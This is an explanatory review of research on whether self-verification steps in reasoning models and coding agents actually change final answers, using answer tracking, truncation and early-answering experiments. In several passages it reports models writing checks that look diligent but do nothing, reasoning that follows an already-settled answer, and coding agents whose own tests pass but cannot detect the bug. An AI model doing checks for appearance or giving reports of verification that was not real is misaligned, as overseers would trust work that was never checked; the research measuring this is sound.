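# Intervention tests of whether an apparent verification step changes a model's final answer

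## What a verification step is, and why its presence does not show that it works

Language models often appear to check their work. After reaching an answer to a math problem, a model may write "wait", derive the result again, try a small case, or run code and compare the output with its answer. Researchers call such passages verification steps or self-checks based on their appearance, but a passage can look like verification without influencing the model's final answer, and only an experiment can show whether it has any influence.

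Checks are common in the output of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. An ordinary language model works through a problem once and stops at the first solution it derives. A reasoning model writes a much longer working-out before it settles on an answer, and may try several routes and go back over earlier results. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced two terms for describing these texts. A candidate answer is a point where the model has stated an answer to the question but may go on writing. A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. To locate either one, a reader must know what quantity the question asks for but need not be able to solve the problem.

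Some models can also use tools, and the most important tool for checking is a code interpreter, which runs code and reports the output. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system built at ByteDance, the model writes a piece of Python between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the model pauses and a sealed-off environment runs the code. The output, or the error message if the code crashed, is inserted into the text between a second pair of markers, and the model continues from there. This inserted text is called the tool return. The model reads it like any other text, and nothing in the mechanism forces the next sentence to agree with it. A trace, or rollout, is the whole record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tool returns.

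Many of these models learn their habits through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic rule compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In ReTool, the reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no reward for the intermediate steps. Feng and colleagues left out a bonus for code that runs, partly so that the model could not learn to collect it without solving the problem.

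### Two traces that look equally careful

A constructed example shows the difficulty. The question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and both counts include the 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

In version A, the model correctly calculates 47. It then writes that it will verify the result, runs a loop over the integers from 1 to 100, gets 47 and answers 47. In version B, the model does not subtract the overlap and calculates 53. It also writes that it will verify the result, runs the same loop, gets 47 and answers 47.

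| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate answer | 47 | 53 |
| Tool return | 47 | 47 |
| Final answer | 47 | 47 |
| Answer if the model stops before running the code | 47 | 53 |

Both traces run the same code as a check and end in the right answer, so a reader who counts checks or grades the traces for diligence will score them alike. They differ only in the last row of the table, which describes something that did not happen in either trace. The check in version A is confirmatory because it leaves the answer unchanged, while the check in version B is corrective because it turns a wrong candidate answer into a right one. A check can also be harmful, as the one in version A would have been if a bug in its loop had made it return 53 and the model had adopted that answer.

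### What the training papers counted

Several papers on training models with code report that checking emerged or increased without being taught directly. The reports probably describe accurately what the models wrote, but they measured different things, and none of the measures fills in the last row of the table.

The ReTool paper describes an "aha moment" of code self-correction. In the trace that Feng and colleagues print, the model is working on a problem about making change with coins, and its code crashes because one block calls a function defined only in an earlier block. The model writes "Oops", notes that the functions need to be in the same scope, and produces a version that runs. This repairs the code but does not check an answer, because the crashed program had returned no result that could confirm or contradict anything. For the conference version of the paper, Feng, Huang and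 colleagues (2026) counted cue words such as "oops", "wait" or "correcting" between a failed block of code and the next block. The frequency peaked early in training, then fell and levelled off, which they attribute to the model writing working code at the first attempt more often. The count would be the same even if the repaired code had no bearing on the final answer.

ReTool compares a model that can use a code interpreter with one trained on text alone. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the model with the interpreter reached 67% and the text-only model reached 40%. That 27-point gap reflects the interpreter as a whole. Feng and colleagues had another model label the purpose of each piece of code, and the two dominant purposes were calculation and verification, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

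Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, drew that line more explicitly. They define code as calculation when it computes a result that the reasoning does not yet contain, and as verification when it validates a result that the reasoning has already derived. The loop in versions A and B is verification by this definition. They compared two models of the same size. In the first, verification made up 68.2% of code use according to one passage and 82.4% according to another. In the second, which was trained on traces that Li and colleagues had edited to discourage needless re-checking, it made up 48.9%. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 81.8% for the first model and 81.3% for the second. Because the edits also moved calculation into code earlier, the comparison cannot show that the first model's extra checks had no effect. It does suggest that the amount of verification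 is a poor guide to accuracy.

*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on 107 reasoning and planning tasks. It reports that the model gradually learned to write code that verifies its answers, a behavior rarely observed before training. The paper's printed trace shows a planning puzzle about moving blocks between stacks. The model's first search program runs out of time, so it switches to a faster algorithm, which returns a list of moves. The model then writes a second program to verify the moves, receives "Correct", and submits the list. As far as the answer goes, this is version A. The tool return that changed the model's course was the earlier timeout, when there was no candidate answer to check.

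The word "Correct" in that trace also came from a program the model wrote itself, and such programs can be wrong. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of coding agents on finite element analysis (the numerical simulation of physical structures), describes agents whose submissions passed their own checks but failed an independent evaluation. This happened often enough to prompt a review of all 249 failed submissions for faults in how the agents tested their work and what they did with the results.

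Researchers sometimes use a second language model, a judge, to identify checks by how the text reads. For example, *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) uses a judge instructed to count mental runs of the code on sample inputs, considerations of edge cases, and statements about loop invariants (conditions that should hold on every pass through a loop). A judge that followed similar instructions for mathematics would find one check in version A and one in version B.

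The most careful count comes from *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks. It counted the distinct verification commands (project tests, inline checks, temporary test programs and runs of the program itself) the agent ran after its final edit to the code. The mean rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late. It also rose on three outside benchmarks, though on one of them only from 0.93 to 0.99.

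The count includes only commands the agent ran after its final edit, so it excludes any test that led the agent to fix a bug. The increase from 2.03 to 2.53 is therefore an increase in checks that left the submitted code unchanged. Corrective checks earlier in the traces may also have increased, but this number does not measure them.

Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than those in which it did not (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Holding the task and the model fixed rules out obvious confounds, such as agents writing more checks on easier tasks, but two attempts at one task can still diverge from the first file the agent opens. An attempt that is going well is more likely to reach a stage where there is something worth testing, while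 an agent that never gets its program to run has little to check. The checks may therefore have caused all, some or none of the 4.2-point difference.

### Why a reward for the final answer keeps idle checks

Outcome reward does not directly train a model to drop checks that do nothing. Under ReTool's rule, version A of the example earns +1 with or without its check, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages checking. Version B earns +1 with its check and −1 without it, so the reward encourages checking.

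How the reward reaches the individual words makes matters worse. Chen and colleagues, like many others, used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at one question and scores each against the group's average. Leaving aside some refinements, every token that the model wrote in an attempt (a token is a word or piece of a word) receives the same weight, proportional to

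(r − r̄) / L

where r is the attempt's reward, 1 or 0, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and L is the length of the attempt in tokens. The tokens of the tool return receive no weight, because the model did not write them.

Suppose the group has five attempts at the divisibility question: version A, version B, one that answers 47 with no check, and two that answer 53 with no check. The average reward is 3/5, so r − r̄ is +0.4 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. In version A, the update strengthens the redundant loop exactly as much as the subtraction of 6 that made the answer right. Across the group, two of the three right attempts contain checks and neither of the wrong ones does, so checking becomes more probable overall, even though the check helped produce the right answer only in version B. The habit also spreads to questions on which the model's first answer is already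 right, because the reward does not depend on whether the check was needed.

We would therefore expect the number of checks to grow whether they often correct wrong answers, correct a few and make no difference elsewhere, or correct none and appear more often in attempts that were already going well.

Some designs add small terms to the reward that do not depend on what a check did. Chen and colleagues subtract 0.1 when an attempt runs past six turns, so a redundant check within the first six turns is not penalized. Li and colleagues subtract 0.1 when every piece of code in an attempt fails, which encourages code that runs, whatever its purpose. They also describe "code result distrust", in which a model recalculates by hand what Python has just computed, and they needed hand-edited examples to discourage it.

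Training can also change a model's checks without making them better at telling right steps from wrong ones. A verifier can err by rejecting right steps or by accepting wrong ones. In experiments with very small transformers, of 1 to 16 million parameters, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that when one kind of error was high before reinforcement learning, training tended to reduce it but increase the other. The paper calls this a "rather superficial (lazy)" way to improve, since a verifier that had become better at checking would make fewer errors of both kinds. That did happen in some cases, including on the easiest problems. These models are far smaller than the ones people use, so the result is better read as showing that this can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

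### Changing one thing and comparing the answers

Filling in the missing row of the table requires an intervention. An experimenter changes one thing in a trace, holds everything else fixed, lets the model finish, and compares the new final answer with the original. If the two differ, the intervention has produced an answer flip. For the divisibility question, the simplest intervention is to stop each trace just before the code and make the model answer immediately. Version A still gives 47, but Version B now gives 53, so the check changed the final answer only in Version B.

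For CodeMidas, Ye and colleagues compared separate attempts, each with its own history. An intervention instead starts from one attempt and branches at the check, so both branches share all the earlier text, including any mistakes or good ideas in it. Because a model's output involves chance, a single pair of branches proves little. Experimenters therefore run many pairs and compare rates.

What to change depends on the question. Deleting the check in version A shows that this answer did not need it, but the check could still change the answer if it found an error. Testing that requires giving the model a reason to change its answer, for instance by making the loop return 46, as experiments with falsified tool returns do. If the model in version A answers 47 whatever the loop reports, the check had no effect on the answer. If it answers 46, the tool return influenced the answer, but the model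 has also replaced a correct result with a false one.

How much this distinction matters depends on how common version A is in real traces. It appears to be very common, because Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the reflections they examined left the existing answer unchanged.

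## Following the answer through a trace: how often checks change it

The figure of over 90% comes from reading finished, unaltered traces. Kang and colleagues located every point where a trace states an answer, scored each answer as right or wrong, and compared it with the next. The method takes few resources and works on any trace whose problem has a known solution. For the two divisibility traces, it recovers the first candidate answer, which is the first row of the table, but not the last row.

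### Finding the candidate answers

The procedure splits a trace at its line breaks and numbers the lines. A second language model, the extractor, then reads the problem and the numbered lines. Kang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and instructed it to determine what quantity the problem asks for and in what form, then list every line that gives this quantity, with the value. The extractor may carry out one mechanical step. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of N and a line reads N = 7000456, it records 456. A line that still needs algebra to reach the answer does not count. A rule-based program then compares each recorded value with the known solution and marks it right or wrong.

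In version B of the divisibility example, the extractor would record 53 where the model finishes its sum and 47 where it adopts the loop's result. It would record 47 again if the model then wrote "so the answer is 47", because it is instructed to record every restatement. The text between two recorded answers counts as a reflection even if it contains no check, which raises the share of reflections that leave the answer unchanged.

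Four annotators reviewed 426 candidate answers that the extractor had found in 100 randomly chosen traces, and accepted 94% of them. They saw only these candidates, so the 94% does not measure how many stated answers the extractor missed. Missing a first answer would do the most damage, because if that answer was wrong and the model later corrected it, the trace would look as if the model had been right at the first attempt. A second test is somewhat reassuring. Kang and colleagues tried two extractor models, each with two differently worded prompts, and all four combinations found the first candidate answer at similar places in the traces. A systematic miss would therefore have to be shared by both models and both prompts.

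Five things can happen between two consecutive candidate answers. If the answer stays the same, the transition is confirmatory, whether the answer is right (47, then 47) or wrong (53, then 53). "Confirmatory" covers both checks that had no error to find and checks that missed one. If the answer changes, the move can be corrective (wrong to right), harmful (right to wrong), or from one wrong answer to another (53, then 48).

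### Eight reasoning models on mathematics problems

Kang and colleagues applied this to eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, others by imitating a stronger model's traces. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five problem sets: 960 on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (32 attempts at every problem), 332 on AMC, an easier American competition, 675 on Olympiad Bench, and 500 on Math500, the easiest set.

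The 90% figure held for every model, and corrective reflections mostly made up less than 2%. Reflections nevertheless took between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, and final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are the averages over the five sets published in the appendix, and the other two are calculated from them.

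| Model | First-answer accuracy | Final accuracy | Net share of first-answer errors repaired | Tokens spent on reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
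| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |

The token shares calculated this way range from 15% to 41%, slightly below the range in the paper's main text. Averaging the five sets' shares does not remove the difference, but it does not affect the argument. Magistral used 41% of its tokens after its first answer and gained 3.0 points, while gpt-oss-20b used 21% and gained 3.1.

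Qwen3-8B can gain 3.5 points even though under 2% of reflections are corrective, because the gain is measured over traces and the 2% over reflections. Qwen3-8B stated between 3.7 and 6.9 candidate answers per trace, depending on the problem set, so each trace has roughly three to six reflections. If each trace has four reflections and 1% of reflections are corrective, up to 4% of traces contain a correction.

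Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more on easy problems, and concluded that reflection is poorly aligned with difficulty. This holds for six of the eight models when reflection is measured by the number of candidate answers. Magistral, for example, stated 9.3 per trace on Math500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b stated more on the harder problems. The finding does not hold for any of the models when reflection is measured in tokens, since all eight wrote more reflection text on AIME than on Math500. Qwen3-8B wrote 3,676 reflection tokens per trace on AIME 2024 and 2,345 on Math500. These made up 26% of the trace on AIME 2024 and 48% on Math500, because the model gave its first answer much sooner on the easier problems.

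The appendix also suggests that reflection helps more on easy problems than the paper's conclusion implies. Averaged over the eight models, final answers were more accurate than first answers by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 3.8 points on Math500 and about 6 points on Olympiad Bench. DeepSeek-R1-0528 improved from 95.2% to 98.4% on Math500, a net reduction of two thirds in its errors, but only from 89.6% to 90.0% on AIME 2024. One possible explanation is that errors on easy problems tend to be slips, which a second look can catch, whereas a model that goes wrong on a hard problem often has no better method to check with. Some of the apparent corrections may also be only changes of notation. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many answers in the other two sets are expressions, and a rule-based grader may mark a correct expression as wrong when the model first writes it in an unusual form.

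*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on AIME, a set of hard problems, wrong traces kept backtracking more than right ones, even after matching for how far along each trace was. Right traces usually backtracked for the first time earlier, at around 2,000 words compared with 3,000 for wrong ones in one group of AIME 2024 traces.

In three cases the final answers were worse than the first ones. The largest drop was 2.1 points, for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AMC. That set has only 332 traces, so the drop amounts to seven traces.

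### What share of checks helps?

The rate at which checks change the answer depends on the denominator. Suppose there are 1,000 traces, each with a first answer, one check and a final answer. The numbers are invented but resemble the published ones.

| First answer | Answer after the check | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 790 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 140 |
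| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 30 |

The 30 corrective checks make up 3% of all checks and 15% of the 200 that had an error to fix. Subtracting the 10 harmful checks leaves a net gain of 20 traces in 1,000, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Someone who pays for the tokens needs the 3%, because it means the model runs about 33 checks for each correction. The 15% measures how good the model is at noticing and repairing its own mistakes. Kang and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability that the next answer is right given that the current one is wrong, to compare models they fine-tuned. A user who sees only final answers cares about the 2-point net gain. A model could have a good correction rate and still no net gain if it spoiled right answers as often as it repaired wrong ones.

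A little algebra shows how the three figures hang together. Let *a* be first-answer accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that a check turns right, and *h* the share of right answers that a check turns wrong. Then

corrective share of all checks = (1 − a) × c

net gain = (1 − a) × c − a × h

In the table, a = 0.8, c = 0.15 and h = 10/800 = 0.0125. If c and h stay the same but the model's first answer is right only 40% of the time, 9% of checks are corrective and accuracy rises by 8.5 points. If the first answer is right 95% of the time, the corrective share falls to 0.75% and the checks lower accuracy by 0.4 points, because there are far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Even a perfect checker could not have a corrective share above 5% here, since only 5% of first answers are wrong.

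We should therefore expect a low corrective share from any model whose first answers are mostly right, and a low share does not by itself show that the checks are poor. The share is also a bad basis for comparing models, since a model that gets more first answers right has fewer errors to correct and will seem worse at checking.

Correct first answers only partly explain why checks rarely change the answer. The eight models had first-answer error rates between 11% and 39%, so they had many errors to correct, but they corrected a net 7% to 19% of them. In the constructed table, 93% of checks are confirmatory, and 140 of those 930 left an error uncorrected.

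Genuine verification leaves a right answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer doesn't by itself show that a check was empty. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 traces containing 1,704 steps flagged as coming after the model had committed to an answer. The answer never changed during those steps, and the paper takes this as a sign of empty continuation, arguing that genuine verification would sometimes have led to a revision. To support that conclusion, one would need to know how many of the 314 committed answers were wrong.

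### Other counts in mathematics

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. It used four models and four of the same problem sets, but examined checks on any result in the working, not only on the final answer. GPT-5 labelled each reflective step as a rethink (a change of approach) or a recheck (a test of something already derived), and labelled whether each recheck exposed a mistake. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks did not. Math500 again had the highest share of reflective steps for all four models.

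A human expert also labelled 1,000 of the steps and found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones. That makes 11% of rechecks corrective, several times the share that Kang and colleagues found. Part of the difference must arise because steps that merely restate the answer don't count as rechecks here. Intermediate results also offer more opportunities for small errors. Under the labelling instructions, a recheck that missed a real error or introduced a new one counted as confirmatory, so these counts don't show any harm the rechecks did.

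The same paper contains a much higher figure. For a method that skips needless rechecks, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, and roughly three in ten had found or corrected an error. The problems were different, and GPT-5 judged a window of text around the start of each recheck instead of a single step. Either difference could affect the figure, so it would be unwise to quote any single percentage as the rate at which models correct themselves.

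Checks that find something can help, according to *ReasoningFlow* (2026). Where a model checked a step locally and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps fed into a right final answer more often than the originals did (20% against 5%). This is a selected group, since it leaves out every check that found nothing, and the 64% means that most of the steps the model replaced had been right. Many such corrections happen before the model has stated any answer, so a method that starts at the first candidate answer misses them and counts their benefit as first-answer accuracy.

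Checks occasionally turn a right answer into a wrong one. In experiments with two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that between 1% and 4% of traces had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end. The rate depended on how often the experimenters elicited an answer along the way, because more probes give more chances to catch a right answer in passing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 AIME cases in which a 32-billion-parameter R1 model lost a right answer when given a larger token budget. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one combinatorics problem, it had the correct answer, 220, then wrote that it should double-check, suspected that it had overcounted, and changed its answer to 198.

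### Finance questions and coding agents

Outside mathematics the evidence is thinner and less uniform. *FinExam-10K* (2026) describes a test on 369 hard finance questions for which a model had written a program that ran. The same model then received the program, its numerical result and the chosen option, and checked the sign, the units, the magnitude and whether the result matched the option. It changed 47 answers. Eleven went from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, a net gain of one question, or 0.27 percentage points. The other 26 changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. The experimenters added this check, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would check unprompted. Corrections made up 23% of the changes, but that share can mislead because it leaves out the ten right answers that became wrong.

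For coding agents, the counterpart of a candidate answer is a patch, the set of changes the agent has made to the code so far. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports in open-source projects. They saved the patch after every step of each run and later scored every distinct version with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never sees. Among runs that ever reached a correct patch, the first patch was correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

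These rates allow for more correction than the mathematics results do. They imply that, in the study's four main combinations of model and benchmark, final patches are correct more often than first patches by about 6 to 23 percentage points. For Qwen3-Coder on the Python version of the benchmark, roughly 36% of first patches and 43.8% of final patches were correct. For Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual version, about 25% of first patches and 48% of final patches were correct.

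Some of the 6 to 23 points come from the agent finishing its work, not from checking. The first patch is the code after the agent's first source edit, so an agent that has to change three files has an incomplete patch after changing the first. The extractor for mathematics, by contrast, would not treat a half-finished sum as a candidate answer. The published counts do not separate finishing the work from repairs prompted by a failed test.

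The role of checks is clearer after the first correct patch, because from then on a check can be corrective only if the agent has first broken something. Verification, which here means running tests, writing test scripts or building the project, made up 48% to 63% of the remaining steps. The patch stayed correct to the end in 61% to 96% of runs, and in 1% to 8% the agent broke it and ended with a wrong one. In the rest, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, which was most common for Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual benchmark, at 31% of runs. A count of corrective checks would credit these repairs but ignore that the agent had caused the errors itself, whereas net correction counts both the change from right to wrong and the change back.

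A check in words can in principle end either way, but a test program may be unable to fail on the bug in question. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, captured 3,730 checks that coding agents had chosen to run and replayed them on the original, buggy code. Of the 2,548 checks that had passed and allowed a comparison, 46.0% carried no information about the bug, mostly because they passed on the buggy code too. In one case, an agent repaired a date-formatting routine and then tested that the output was a string. The bug was in how the routine handled regional formats, so the test would have passed before the repair. Of the runs in which the agent received no extra feedback, 23.8% ended with a patch for which every passing check was uninformative.

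Any count will label a check of this kind confirmatory, along with a check that would have caught the bug had it still been there, because the transitions are the same for both.

### What the model would have answered

Following the answer shows that it was 53 before the check and 47 after, but not that the model would have answered 53 without the check. The model might have noticed the overlap in its next sentence anyway. A single reflection can also include several steps, such as a doubt, a new method and a code run, and following the answer doesn't identify which of them mattered.

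The same uncertainty affects answers that did not change. Suppose the model in version A becomes less confident in its 47, runs the loop, gets 47 and keeps its answer. Without the loop, its confidence might have kept falling until it settled on another answer, as in the combinatorics problem where 220 became 198. The check would then have preserved a right answer, but a count of transitions would record only that the answer was right before and after the check.

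The answer a model has written down can also differ from the answer it would give if stopped. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) studied this in clinical cases, using a Gemma model adapted for maternal and child health. In 94 cases, the version trained with reinforcement learning failed to deliver a usable answer within its limit. A fixed set of rules found a stated diagnosis in 75 of those unfinished traces. When the evaluation software then made the model finish, the model gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75, compared with 58 of 75 for the version without reinforcement learning. The last stated answer is therefore a good guess at what the model will say when it has to stop, but it differed from the final answer in about 11% of these traces with reinforcement learning and 23% without.

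A model's answer can also change without the model stating the new one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) had models answer after each reasoning step and found about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and soon changed back. Tasks that involved tools or search had fewer. Most of these flips would not appear in a list of candidate answers.

Comparing whole runs under different instructions addresses the question more directly, though only in aggregate. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks. The number of tasks each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant.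 However, an agent that writes no new tests can still run the project's existing ones, and the comparison is between separate runs, as with CodeMidas.

When Kang and colleagues instead stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Its final answers had been 3.5 points more accurate than its first ones, so the drop was slightly larger than that gap.

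## Cutting the trace off before the check

The 3.8-point drop comes from a truncation experiment, in which the experimenter cuts a trace off before a check and makes the model answer from what remains.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on a question and save the whole trace, including the final answer.
2. Choose a cut point. To test one particular check, cut just before it begins. To see when the answer settles, repeat the test with a cut after every sentence.
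3. Give the model the question and the text before the cut, exactly as it wrote them.
4. Insert the marker that ends the model's thinking section, and usually add a cue such as "The final result is", so that the model answers next.
5. Sample the answer several times. Do the same with the uncut trace and the same cue.
6. Count how often the answer from the cut trace differs from the full trace's answer. Separately, count how often each of them is right.

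Step 5 includes the uncut trace because the cue itself might change the answer. Step 6 has two counts because the share of changed answers measures how much the removed text influenced the answers, and the difference in accuracy measures whether it improved them.

In version A of the divisibility example, the cut falls after the model has written 47 and before the sentence that introduces the check. In version B it falls after 53. Suppose the experimenter samples 20 answers from each (these numbers are invented). Version A gives 47 every time, so removing the loop causes no answer flips. Version B gives 53 in 18 samples and 47 in two, because the model occasionally corrects for the overlap while writing its answer. The flip rate is 90%, so the model did not need the loop in the remaining 10% of samples, although the loop appears solely responsible for the correction in the original trace.

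Truncation compares doing the check with stopping immediately. It does not show what would have happened if the model had skipped the check and kept reasoning, which would have given version B more chances to find the overlap.

A model may also keep calculating when cued to stop. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes truncation tests on arithmetic with four-digit and six-digit numbers. The experimenters allowed 16 tokens for each early answer and excluded cases in which the model resumed calculating, because these would make an answer seem available earlier than it was. They counted an answer as settled only if it stayed correct at every later cut.

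### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or follows a conclusion the model has already reached. A 175-billion-parameter chat model wrote 100 pieces of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They then cut each piece off after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and each time asked the model for the "single, most likely answer".

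On three tasks, all school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Step 6 has two counts because reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning had its second-largest influence, yet accuracy rose by only one point, from 42% to 43%, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

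These traces averaged four sentences, which left little room for checks. More recent experiments apply the same test to reasoning models, whose traces run to thousands of tokens.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answer usually matched the final one from the start of the reasoning, well before a second model reading the trace could predict that answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers started much less accurate and improved gradually. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in traces where the model's confidence in its answer shifted a lot. This suggests that such passages often accompany real uncertainty, although results were mixed on whether they occurred at the same time as the shifts.

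Smaller models show a similar pattern. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the forced answer of Qwen3-4B changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. In the other 68%, its final answer matched the one it gave with no reasoning.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence, forced the model to answer at that point, and measured its confidence in the answer. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The text that followed often included hedging and re-checking, but the forced answer hardly changed.

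Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence in the right answer, so the result does not come from questions the model could answer immediately. However, they compared each forced answer with the model's final answer rather than the known solution, so the result does not show how many of the later checks missed an error.

The loss of accuracy from cutting a trace short depends on where the cut falls. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, divided DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on Math500 problems at points where the model was least certain of its next word, often at words such as "wait" or "check". Dropping the last segment removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6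 points, which more than doubled the error rate.

Kang and colleagues report that this model's final answers on Math500 were 5.6 points more accurate than its first answers. The 0.2-point loss from removing the last segment is consistent with that, because the shortened trace can still contain earlier checks.

Cutting the reasoning short can also raise accuracy. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that ending the reasoning as soon as a score passed a threshold raised accuracy from 46.0% to 48.4% and reduced changes from right to wrong from 5.4% to zero. But the score combines the model's confidence in its current answer with whether that answer is correct, and nobody knows whether it is correct when using the model on a new problem. The paper calls this an "oracle" test, and the result is best read as an upper limit on what stopping at the right moment could achieve.

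### Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer

Kang and colleagues built a version that does not need the known solution. They trained two small models, both based on Qwen3-1.7B, to decide when Qwen3-8B should stop thinking. A detector receives the question and one sentence of the trace at a time, and predicts whether the sentence contains a candidate answer. When it finds a candidate answer, the thinking section closes and Qwen3-8B writes its final response.

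Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the question alone, before the reasoning begins, whether reflection is likely to correct an error. They labelled each training question by whether a saved trace had moved from a wrong answer to a right one. If the classifier flags a question, Qwen3-8B may continue to its third candidate answer. The researchers set the flag threshold at only 0.05, which favors more reflection.

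The table compares the results with the accuracy of the first candidate answers in full traces. All figures are percentages.

| Problem set | First answer in full traces | Final answer in full traces | Stopped at first detected answer | Stopped, with classifier | Tokens saved without / with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 28.7 / 21.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 23.2 / 21.7 |
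| AMC | 91.6 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 36.5 / 34.1 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 28.4 / 19.1 |
| Math500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 49.4 / 37.6 |
| Average | 81.2 | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 29.9 / 24.5 |

Stopping at the first detected answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. With the classifier, the saving was 24.5% and accuracy was 81.8%. The 3.8-point drop, which Kang and colleagues call modest, raises the share of wrong answers by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. On Math500 that share more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

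The average loss nearly matches the 3.5-point gain from reflection, as one would expect if stopping simply returned the first answer. But the individual problem sets do not fit this explanation, and the averages match only because the differences nearly cancel out. On AIME 2024, reflection added only 0.4 points in the full traces, yet stopping lowered accuracy by 4.2. The stopped model also scored below its own first-answer accuracy on AIME 2025 and AMC, but above it on Olympiad Bench and Math500, by 4.2 and 2.2 points.

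Detector mistakes probably explain part of the pattern. In version A of the divisibility example, the model might write "33 + 20 = 53" on one line and subtract 6 on the next. A detector that has seen only the question and the first line could easily take 53 for the answer. The model would then have to answer before finishing its first solution, and any resulting error would look like an effect of removing the check, even though the check in version A does nothing. If the detector instead misses the first answer and detects a later one, some checks stay in the trace, and the experiment understates how much they contribute.

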